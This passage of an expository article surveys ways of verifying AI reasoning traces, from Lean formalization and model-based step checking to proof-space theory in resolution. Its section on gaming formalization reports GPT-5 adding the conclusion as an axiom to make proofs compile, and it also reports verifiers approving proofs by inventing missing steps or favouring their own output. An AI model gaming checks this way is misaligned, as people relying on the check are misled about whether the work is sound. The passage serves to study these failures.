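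Chen and colleagues also tried having the model write complete Lean proofs. Few compiled, and those that did were typically a single command calling one of Lean's automatic tools, with little relation to the prose. The structured entries match the prose better, but they are not guaranteed to cover all of it.

### A proof that skips the steps

A trace might contain the argument that n is a multiple of 4, so it is a multiple of 8, so it is even. The first inference is wrong, as n = 12 shows. But every multiple of 4 is even, so a prover given only the starting point and the conclusion will find a proof and miss the bad step. In general, a proof that a implies c does not show that the steps from a to b and from b to c were sound. A prover used this way would also miss the error in the faulty version of Euclid's proof in the previous section.

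Provers do take such shortcuts. In *ProofFlow*, Cabral, Do and colleagues (2025) translated proofs of 184 undergraduate-level theorems into Lean. In one proof, the author had derived the third result from the second, but the prover derived it from the first, which left the second unused. This happens easily when the prover can use everything that came before.

ProofFlow, by Cabral and colleagues, first builds a dependency graph of the written proof. It then turns each step into a separate Lean lemma and gives the prover only that step's own premises. Cabral and colleagues score each step on whether the Lean version compiles, means the same as the original and uses the same premises. ProofFlow averaged 0.545 out of 1, compared with 0.123 for translating the whole proof at once and 0.072 for translating step by step with all earlier steps available. The comparison somewhat favours ProofFlow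 because it enforces its own graph, so it automatically gets full marks for using the right premises.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the first error in a proof written in ordinary language. A result from Lean counts as evidence only if it concerns the particular inference in question and is faithful to what the proof's author wrote. FaithSieve breaks the proof into small transitions, each with the assumptions available at that point and the goal still to be proved. A model flags suspicious transitions, and FaithSieve investigates the earliest one and a few transitions before it. Depending on how suspicious a transition looks, the prover tries either to prove it or to refute it. If the prover runs out of time, FaithSieve draws no conclusion.

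Experts marked the first error, if any, in GPT-4o's proofs of 350 olympiad-style problems. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 72.3% of cases when it read the proofs directly. With FaithSieve, it did so in 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues removed FaithSieve's division of proofs into small transitions, the figure fell to 60.9%, well below the result from direct reading.

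### A formula that says something else

Faithfulness mattered in these experiments too. FaithSieve gives every Lean statement a score, √(P × C) × H, where each part runs from 0 to 1. P measures how well the statement preserves the premises, C does the same for the conclusion, and H covers the statement as a whole, including whether an implication runs in the right direction. A translation that kept the conclusion but lost half the premises would have P = 0.5 and C = 1, so it could score at most 0.71. FaithSieve revises low-scoring statements and ignores the results of any it can't repair. When Wang and colleagues relaxed this filter, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 70.9%, again slightly below its accuracy from reading alone. The formal check still depends on informal judgment, because a language model assigns the scores.

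A model can also cheat easily by changing the statement so that its proof compiles. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether models do this. It defines gaming as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof to succeed when a faithful translation would not, regardless of the model's intent. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025, translated 303 logic problems into Lean and tried to prove or refute the conclusions.

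In one version of the test, each model wrote the translation and the proof together. Kim and colleagues asked it to prove the conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. If both attempts succeeded, at least one translation was probably wrong. This happened on only 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, and on at most four after they removed eight problems with faulty premises or labels. Even with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, the models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming.

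In another version, the model first wrote the translation and then had to write a proof without changing the translation. GPT-5 broke this rule in 107 of 909 runs by adding axioms. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. A program can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. One problem distinguished between winning *at a place* and winning *an event* held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Its trace included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 kept the distinction. When it couldn't complete the proof, it added the conclusion as an axiom, but it reported its answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's error is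 harder to detect because its translation and its proof agree with each other. Kim and colleagues' judging model missed some errors of this kind.

A translation can also go wrong even when each sentence is translated correctly. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) used a rule-based program to translate 187 questions from their own logic benchmark into Lean. Lean's results matched the benchmark's labels on 104 of the 105 items that followed from the premises (99.0%), but on only 30 of the 82 labelled false (36.6%).

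"False" has a different meaning in the benchmark than in Lean. Suppose the premises are that Anne is kind and that kind people are happy, from which it follows that Anne is happy. If someone deletes the rule about kind people, the benchmark labels "Anne is happy" as false because nothing supports it any more. Logicians call this a closed-world reading. Lean would need a proof that Anne is *not* happy, and the remaining premise doesn't provide one. Lean confirmed none of the 20 items labelled false among the questions from which Bao and colleagues had deleted an essential rule.

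People use closed-world reasoning all the time. Someone who sees no 9:15 train in a timetable concludes that there isn't one. To make this a valid deduction, a translator has to add the premise that the timetable lists every train.

### Two very large translations

Published mathematics is now much quicker to translate into logic. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that people expected a formal version to take years because they would have to fill the gaps in the human proof and formalize much of the published work it relies on. Only a small fraction of mathematics had been formalized. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely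 scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

The classification of finite simple groups is larger still. Groups are mathematical structures that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Scientific American (2015) put the full proof at some 15,000 pages, or nearer 10,000 by some estimates, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In October 2026, Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, which fits Avigad's view that informal proofs can tolerate small mistakes.

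These projects had an advantage that a checker of traces lacks. To trust the formal proof of Fermat's theorem, a reader has to confirm only that the final statement and the definitions behind it are right. Lean checks the rest, and any valid proof will do. To find out whether a particular trace is valid, a reader has to compare every step with its formula. A hundred-step trace needs a hundred such comparisons, however fast the prover is.

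### Claims with no formal counterpart

Mathematical terms also have exact definitions. Much of what models write about has none. Asked whether a restaurant can refuse a late delivery, a model might write:

1. The fish arrived nine days late.
2. The contract allows a reasonable delay.
3. Nine days is probably not reasonable for fresh fish.
4. Let me look at the clause on refunds.
5. So the restaurant can most likely refuse it.

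Step 1 is a subtraction of dates, which a program can check. Step 2 can become a rule with a symbol called "reasonable", but the solver doesn't use the word's meaning. It can derive what follows if nine days is reasonable, or if it isn't, but not which is true. Someone has to supply that as a premise, and the restaurant and the supplier would disagree about it.

The logic in these systems also has no word for "probably" or "most likely". A translator who drops these words makes the claim stronger than the model did, and using probability theory instead requires numbers that the trace doesn't give. Generalizations with exceptions are also hard to translate. "Fresh fish spoils within days" is good advice, but as a statement about all fresh fish, it is false if a single one lasts longer.

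Step 4 is a plan, so there is nothing to prove and a checker can skip it. But a solver can't judge whether the plan was a sensible next step, which is a fair question about the reasoning. To check step 3, a verifier has to read the sentence and know something about fish.

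## How well do models and people find errors by reading a trace?

A solver can't check whether nine days is a reasonable delay for fresh fish, so a person or another language model has to read the claim in ordinary language. This verifier usually either reads the whole trace and says whether it contains a mistake, or checks one step at a time, seeing only that step and its premises.

### The whole trace or one step at a time

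In 2023, asking a model to check a whole chain of reasoning at once hardly worked. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ChatGPT without worked examples accepted at least 96% of the valid chains in each of six sets of questions but caught at most 6% of the flawed ones.

In Natural Program, the researchers' alternative, the model first numbers the facts in the question, then starts each step with the numbers of the statements it uses. If step 7 cites statements 2 and 5, a program can show the verifier only those two statements and step 7. The verifier may still use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November.

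Researchers also needed traces with reliable labels to test verifiers. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a set of 1,002 answers by three models, with 3,360 steps. Annotators judged facts and inferences separately. If a model says that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more, the conclusion counts as a correct inference even though the figure for Texas is wrong.

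Of the 1,250 steps that drew an inference, 1,063 were correct. But only 200 of the answers were correct throughout, with every factual claim fully supported by a Wikipedia passage. This test is strict, because a true claim fails if the search finds no suitable passage. The annotators also disagreed a good deal, scoring 0.46 for inferences and 0.49 for facts on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jacovi and colleagues set aside another 224 answers because, on at least one step, no three of the five annotators chose the same label.

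### Finding the premises afterwards

Natural Program only works if the model cites its premises as it writes, and most traces don't include these citations. Mukherjee and colleagues recover the premises afterwards, with a method they call PARC (premise-augmented reasoning chains). They tried two approaches. In the aggregative approach, a model sees the question and all the earlier steps, and lists the premises of the current step. In the dyadic approach, the model considers one earlier step at a time and decides whether it is a premise. For a trace of 20 steps, the dyadic approach takes 190 queries, compared with about 20 for the aggregative approach.

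They tested both on PERL, a dataset they built from Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to problems in four collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. They sampled 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong one. They also had GPT-4o plant errors in the right ones and adjust the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with four premise labels and five error labels.

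Missing a premise is worse than listing one too many, because the verifier may need the missing premise to check a step. With the aggregative approach, GPT-4o found between 90% and 94% of the premises, depending on the collection, and between 69% and 86% of the steps it listed were premises. It was less selective with the dyadic approach. On correct solutions to the school problems, it found 99% of the premises instead of 94%, but the share of listed steps that were premises fell from 89% to 75%. The extra steps were often indirect premises. In the shopping sum, for example, the price of the notebooks is an indirect premise of the change.

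Checking then takes three stages. A model first looks for miscalculations in each step alone, then decides whether the step is consistent with its premises. Finally, a program follows the arrows in the dependency graph and marks every valid step that relies on a wrong one. The table compares this method with showing the model all the earlier steps. It gives the share of steps that each model classified correctly in school problems where the final answer was wrong.

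| | Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 3.1 70B, PARC | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, PARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Steps with an error of their own | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Valid steps that rely on an error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The largest gain is in the last row, where PARC has a program do the tracing. The middle row, with gains of 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, is better evidence that a verifier benefits from seeing less. Across all four collections and all kinds of solution, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points.

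Both models also rejected more correct steps, and for a weak model this can outweigh the benefit. On competition problems it had answered correctly, Llama 3.1 8B classified 90.6% of the steps in its own solutions correctly with everything in view, but only 51.0% with PARC. Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. With PARC, GPT-4o classified 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions to school problems with planted errors, but only 65.2% where the errors were Llama's own.

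A later paper, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), gives PARC less support in tests of four models on the school problems in ProcessBench. With PARC, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 58.0% on flawed solutions but fell from 98.5% to 83.9% on correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was already the best at finding errors, and its accuracy on flawed solutions fell slightly, from 80.7% to 77.8%. Stronger models may be less easily distracted by irrelevant steps, in which case hiding those steps would help less.

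### Checking harder proofs

ProcessBench has become too easy as a test of whether models can tell if a solution contains an error. Most long-reasoning models now score above 90% on this task, according to *OPV* (2025), though many open models still have trouble locating the error. The benchmark's solutions came from models that did not write long traces and made fairly elementary mistakes.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps, accepting a step only if it was both true and justified, and rejected 780 of them.

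They also rejected any step that relied on an earlier mistake, which PARC would label an accumulation error. Other test sets avoid this issue by asking only for the first error. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic, does this because it is hard to say whether a step that uses a false result is wrong. Scores from different test sets therefore can't be compared directly.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a verifier that accepts everything gets 50%. GPT-5 did best, with 86.5%. When it had to name the first error in a solution, or say that there was none, it scored 70.6%. This rose to 76.7% when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first step it rejected as its answer.

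The weakest verifiers accepted nearly every step, much as ChatGPT had in 2023. A stronger one, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, still missed serious gaps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Reasoning longer helped verifiers. But when a small model, gpt-oss-20B, judged each solution up to 16 times with little reasoning, the majority verdict was hardly better than a single one.

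In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six newer models mark whole olympiad proofs as correct or incorrect. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, because it rejected too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a verifier working this way can miss how another part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. If so, checking too narrowly can make even strong models less accurate.

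For pass-or-fail grading, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open models do as well as frontier models at 1% to 10% of the cost. Awarding partial marks is harder. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had models grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts scored 0.76 with each other. Models that simply graded the solutions scored below 0.70 against the human grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best score was 0.53. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose developers have both since released newer models.

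Outside mathematics, it can be unclear what a verifier should look for. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers models that use tools such as search engines. Verifiers struggled most with neutral steps, which neither help nor harm, and often rated them as helpful. A search may look pointless until the model uses the result ten steps later, so a verifier that sees only the search can't judge its value.

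### Right answers with invalid steps

One school problem is to find how much more likely Jerry is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct calculation is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. In an example from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, GPT-3.5 counted only two numbers above 3 and only three of the nine pairs of even numbers. It therefore calculated 1/3 − 1/12, which also equals 1/4.

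Sometimes a model writes the right answer without deriving it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and in the next step writes x = 73, which is correct.

Estimates of how often models reach the right answer through flawed reasoning vary widely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier study by Mahdavi and colleagues, which used 455 olympiad problems. Of the solutions in which OpenAI's o1 reached the right answer, only 12.5% were fully correct. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0. The 2026 paper finds that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models.

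In the physics solutions collected by Yeadon and colleagues, the number of errors depends heavily on what counts as one. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a false step, but only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In eight of the 24, the error was in an abandoned line of reasoning or the model repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. One of the two solutions without a valid argument answered a question about how a mute changes a model of a violin's vibrations. It correctly identified a decrease but gave a bad reason for it. The decrease comes from the mute's added weight.

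So about 16% of the right answers had an error somewhere, but only about 1% depended on a bad argument. Olympiad marking is closer to counting every error, since a solution can lose marks for a gap even if its conclusion still holds. A user who only needs the conclusion may care more about whether it depends on a bad argument.

Verifiers are not good at finding flawed steps in correct answers. *EngTrace* (2025) tests models on engineering problems. A model acting as judge flagged 15 steps in correct answers, and an expert confirmed that seven were errors. Even with a program to check the arithmetic, the judge found only 36% of the flawed steps in these answers.

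Telling the verifier the right answer doesn't seem to help either. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four small models flawed traces with and without the right answer. They compared each model's results on three types of error and found no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons. When a trace already ends in the right answer, checking it against an answer key won't reveal the bad step.

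### What people can check

People find long traces hard to follow. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). The users complained that traces were too long and repetitive, and several could not connect conclusions to their premises once a model had gone back and corrected itself. One noticed that the model "usually forgets the operational logic used earlier".

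The researchers then built ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for finding errors in a trace. It finds premises with PARC's aggregative approach, searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and tests inferences with the solver Z3. It shows each step as a circle and draws red lines from a suspected error to the later steps that rely on it.

On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, the automatic part of ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. ReasonDiag's designers preferred to catch more errors and leave the false alarms to the user, who still has a shorter list to check.

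Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. A mathematics student checked a 97-step calculation with a wrong result. She started from the answer, followed the red lines back, and found a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the thousands digit. Another user looked at a question about baseball statistics, where the model first wrote that it was not sure of a figure and then treated it as established in later steps.

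Participants gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. They rated the display of how errors spread lower, at 5.44. One said that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps were connected. These ratings and comments are opinions, so they don't establish that users found more errors than they would have by reading the plain text.

In *Ender* (2026), about a dozen students answered questions about geometry proofs, including whether a proof contained a mistake. Students with a visual aid got 80.5% right, compared with 58.2% for those without it. The proofs were short school exercises, far simpler than a long raw trace.

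Experts do better, but they are slow. Labeling *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, about 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review. Experts also disagree about how serious an error is. The two who graded the olympiad solutions for Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sun (2026) notes in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* that the model reasoned entirely in ordinary mathematical language. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Few traces lead to results important enough to attract nine expert readers, so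 models will do most of the checking.

### When the verifier makes the same mistake

When one model checks another's reasoning, the checker may be prone to the same errors as the writer. Both may have been trained on much the same text, so the checker may accept a flawed argument that the writer produced.

Naik and colleagues found two common ways that models approve bad proofs. In one case, the proof combined two inequalities invalidly, and GPT-OSS-120B repeated the reasoning and accepted it. In another, the proof left out an essential justification, and the model made one up and passed the proof without reporting the gap.

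A model may also favour its own work. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader built on OpenAI's o3 showed some bias towards proofs by o3. It also gave too much credit to proofs with an impressive framework whose basic conditions nobody had checked. Outside mathematics, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks from Epoch's own research.

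In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which looks like favouritism. It also had the most trouble catching errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so they may just have been harder to spot.

Pandit and colleagues report a more hopeful result. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged accurately when checking its own solution was higher than the share it had gotten right. If a model had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so the models must have caught some of their own mistakes.

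The same model can also notice different errors when given different instructions. Because models tend to fill gaps in proofs, Naik and colleagues asked the verifier to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. With a set of 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors, although no single prompt was enough to find them all. The prompts were too strict to use on their own, and with some of them the model rejected more than a third of the correct proofs. A second set of prompts produced 12 verdicts, and a proof passed if at least eight were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

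There is no agreed rule for combining verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that neither a unanimous vote nor a majority vote won outright, although it had predicted that requiring unanimity would work best.

More prompts may not help if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Sun tested a verifier on 21 proofs of research-level results, 10 of which were flawed. The verifier read each proof as a whole and caught 8 of the flawed ones. It missed two that contained false mathematical claims, which were unfamiliar to the model and presented in a way that looked rigorous.

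Sun's alternative makes the verifier write out each step in more detail and give a proof or a precise citation for every outside result. The verifier then rejected all 10 flawed proofs, but it also failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones. One of these relied on a convention that specialists take for granted, that a certain kind of group is "linear", which the model did not recognize and would not assume. Twenty-one proofs are too few to estimate error rates, but demanding a source is a sensible response to unfamiliar claims, since a verifier can do it even when it cannot tell whether the claim is true.

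### Rewriting the proof in blocks

A verifier may miss context if it reads a proof one step at a time, and may lose track if it reads the whole proof at once. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* by rewriting the proof first. A model divides it into blocks, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The verifier then checks one block at a time, assuming that any results the block cites from other blocks are correct.

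A flawed olympiad solution illustrates this. An early block proves that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later block treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The two passages are some distance apart in the original solution, but the later block lists the earlier result among its premises, and the verifier detected the mismatch.

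On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight attempts, with or without the rewriting. With the rewriting, it raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. These errors were much harder to find, and both methods missed roughly 40% of them.

The last test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single attempt, GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors by reading the proofs directly and 66% by checking blocks. About three-quarters of its objections were correct with either method.

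Showing the model less at once accounts for only part of the benefit. GPT-5.4 mini still did better with the rewritten *Hard2Verify* proofs than with the originals when it read the rewritten proofs all at once, probably because the rewriting had made premises explicit. Checking the original steps one by one worked less well than the full method, whether or not the model could see the rest of the solution.

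Barkallah and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much text a verifier needs. If every block is short and uses only a few others, and blocks are not nested too deeply, then the number of checks grows with the length of the proof but the text needed for each check does not. The theorem assumes that the proof is already in this form. It counts only the text the verifier reads in one check, not the earlier results that must be stored until a later block uses them.

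## What is proof space, and what is known about it?

Proof space is the largest number of lines a verifier must hold in memory at once. Logicians have studied it since the late 1990s as part of proof complexity, the study of how large proofs have to be. Their theorems are about formal proofs in very simple languages, where it is clear what counts as a line and when a line is no longer needed.

### Proof systems and resolution

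Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the field its general definition of a proof system in 1979. As Nordström (2013) explains in *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs*, a proof system is a procedure that takes a statement and a string of symbols and accepts or rejects the pair. It has to meet three conditions:

- For every true statement, it accepts at least one string, which is a proof of the statement.
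- For a false statement, it accepts no string.
- Its running time is at most some fixed power of the combined length of the statement and the string.

The third condition makes proofs quick to check relative to their length, but they can be very long. Beck (2017), in *Time and Space in Proof Complexity*, illustrates this with formulas built from true-or-false variables. A choice of values that makes a formula true is a short proof that such a choice exists. If there is no such choice, the obvious proof goes through all 2ⁿ choices for the n variables. No known proof system always gives a much shorter proof. Most researchers believe none exists, and proving this would also show that P ≠ NP.

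Researchers have studied resolution more than any other proof system. Each line of a resolution proof is a clause, a list of variables and negated variables joined by "or". The proof, called a refutation, starts from given clauses and derives a contradiction, which shows that the given clauses can't all be true. To prove a statement, one refutes its negation.

Resolution has a single rule, in which ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and A and B are the remaining parts of the two clauses:

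From A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, infer A ∨ B.

For example, from "the train is late or the clock is fast" and "the train is not late or the board shows a delay", we can conclude "the clock is fast or the board shows a delay". The rule is sound because x is either true or false. If x is true, something in B must be true, and if x is false, something in A must be. A refutation ends when the rule is applied to x and ¬x, which leaves the empty clause, written ⊥. The empty clause is false because it contains nothing that could be true.

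Resolution also matters in practice because the best SAT solvers, which engineers use to check chip and software designs, in effect search for resolution refutations. A solver learns a new clause from each dead end, but it doesn't have room to keep them all. Nordström describes memory as the main bottleneck for solvers, apart from running time.

### A proof on a blackboard

Armin Haken suggested studying the space of proofs at a workshop in Toronto in 1998, and Juan Luis Esteban and Jacobo Torán began the formal work. They treated a refutation as work on a blackboard that starts out empty. There are three possible moves:

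- write down one of the given clauses
- infer a new clause from clauses on the board, and write it down
- erase a clause.

The proof is finished when ⊥ is on the board. Anyone who needs an erased clause again has to rewrite it or derive it again.

Suppose the given clauses are x, ¬x ∨ y and ¬y. They could mean that it is raining, that the street is wet if it is raining, and that the street is not wet. One refutation goes like this:

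| Move | On the board afterwards | Number of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write x | x | 1 |
| 2. Write ¬x ∨ y | x, ¬x ∨ y | 2 |
| 3. Infer y | x, ¬x ∨ y, y | 3 |
| 4. Erase x | ¬x ∨ y, y | 2 |
| 5. Erase ¬x ∨ y | y | 1 |
| 6. Write ¬y | y, ¬y | 2 |
| 7. Infer ⊥ | y, ¬y, ⊥ | 3 |

Four measures describe its size:

- Its length is 5, the number of times a clause was written down or inferred. Erasing is free.
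- Its width is 2, the number of variables in its widest clause.
- Its clause space is 3, the largest number of clauses on the board at once. This is what proof space means for resolution.
- Its total space is 4, the largest number of variables on the board at once, counting repetitions. The board reaches this after move 3.

The order of the moves affects the space. Writing down all three given clauses before inferring anything would put four clauses on the board after y is inferred, though the length would still be 5. No order can reduce the space below three, because the last inference requires two premises and a conclusion. Filmus, Lauria and colleagues (2014), in *From Small Space to Small Width in Resolution*, note that this minimum applies to every refutation unless ⊥ is one of the given clauses.

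The length, width or space of a *formula* is the smallest value among all its refutations. The shortest refutation may not be the one that needs the least space, and several theorems below concern this difference.

### The pebble game

The pebble game is a way to study the blackboard while ignoring the content of the clauses. One player plays it on a dependency graph, where a pebble on a dot means that the dot's line is on the board. The player may put a pebble on a dot only when all its premises have pebbles. Given clauses have no premises, so they can receive a pebble at any time. The player may remove any pebble at any time and wins by putting a pebble on the last line. A graph's pebbling number is the smallest number of pebbles needed to win.

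Computer scientists were already using this game in the 1970s to work out how many memory registers a program needs. Esteban and Torán originally defined the space of a refutation as the smallest number of pebbles needed to pebble its graph. The next section covers whether pebbles are also a fair model of what a human reader keeps in mind.

For the hundred-item receipt in the first section, a player who first pebbles every subtotal needs 101 pebbles, including one for the first sum, while a player who keeps a running total needs three.

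The receipt is easy because each number is used only once. When a proof uses a line again much later, the player must either leave the pebble there or derive the line a second time. Suppose a proof derives 100 lines in a row, a₁ to a₁₀₀, each from the one before. It then derives b₁ to b₁₀₀ in the same way, except that each b also uses one of the a's, in reverse order. So b₁ uses a₁₀₀, b₂ uses a₉₉, and so on down to a₁. Here are three strategies:

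| Strategy | Pebbles needed | Lines derived, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every a until its b has used it | 101 | 200 |
| Keep every tenth a, and derive the others again in blocks of ten | 20 | 281 |
| Keep none of the a's, and start again from a₁ each time | 3 | 5,150 |

Going from 101 pebbles to 20 costs only 81 extra steps, but going from 20 to 3 costs nearly 5,000.

### Short proofs can be made fairly narrow

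Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson proved the main theorem connecting length and width. Let n be the size of a formula whose clauses all have at most some fixed number of variables, and let L be the length of its shortest refutation. Then it has a refutation whose width is at most

c · √(n · log L)

for some constant c. If L is at most a fixed power of n, the width is at most of order √(n log n), where "of order" means up to a constant factor.

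The converse follows from counting clauses. A formula with v variables has at most (2v)ʷ different clauses of width w or less, so a narrow refutation can't be very long unless it repeats clauses. With 100 variables and width 3, there are at most 200³, or 8 million, clauses. Without a limit on width there are 3¹⁰⁰, since each variable can appear plain, appear negated or be absent.

Researchers mostly use the theorem to show that proofs must be long. If every refutation of a formula must contain a clause that mentions, say, a tenth of the variables, then every refutation is exponentially long. According to *Supercritical Space-Width Trade-offs for Resolution* (2016), this method can yield almost all known lower bounds on resolution length.

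However, Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's proof turns a short refutation into a narrow one that may be exponentially longer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a refutation that is both short and narrow.

### Small space makes narrow proofs possible

Albert Atserias and Víctor Dalmau proved in 2003 that the width of a formula is at most its clause space plus a constant. Filmus and colleagues give the exact bound. If each clause in the formula has at most k variables and the formula has a refutation with space s, then it also has one of width at most s + k − 3.

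Atserias and Dalmau's argument relied on games from another part of logic. Filmus and colleagues found an elementary argument. They negate the contents of the board after each move, rewrite each result as clauses, and read the list backwards. Each new clause takes at most one item from each clause on the board, so a board with few clauses gives narrow clauses.

For the refutation above, the board at move 5 holds only y, and its negation is ¬y. At move 2, the board holds x and ¬x ∨ y, which together amount to "x and y", and the negation is ¬x ∨ ¬y. At move 1, the negation is ¬x. The empty board at the start counts as true, so its negation is ⊥. In reverse order, this gives:

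1. ¬y, which is a given clause
2. ¬x ∨ ¬y, which is weaker than line 1 and so follows from it
3. ¬x, from line 2 and the given clause ¬x ∨ y
4. ⊥, from line 3 and the given clause x

This is a new refutation of the same formula. Its width is 2, exactly the bound of 3 + 2 − 3.

Together with the counting argument, the theorem implies that a formula that can be refuted in small space also has a short refutation. For example, if a family of formulas needs only constant space, then the length of their shortest refutations grows no faster than a fixed power of the formulas' size. The short refutation may not be the one that uses small space.

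### How much space a proof of a given length needs

Even a formula that requires an extremely long refutation doesn't require a huge board. A prover can try out values for the variables one at a time and backtrack at each contradiction. With n variables, this may take exponentially many steps, but it never requires more than about n clauses on the board. For example, pigeonhole formulas state that m + 1 pigeons fit into m holes with no two sharing, and Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of them is exponentially long. Researchers use hard formulas to test language models, as a later section describes.

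The length of a refutation limits how much space it needs. In the 1970s, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that any graph with n dots, and a limited number of arrows into each, can be pebbled with order n/log n pebbles. Any resolution refutation of length L can therefore be rearranged to use space of order L/log L. This saving is small. For a million lines, log L is about 20 in base 2, so the board would still need room for about 50,000 clauses, ignoring the constant factor.

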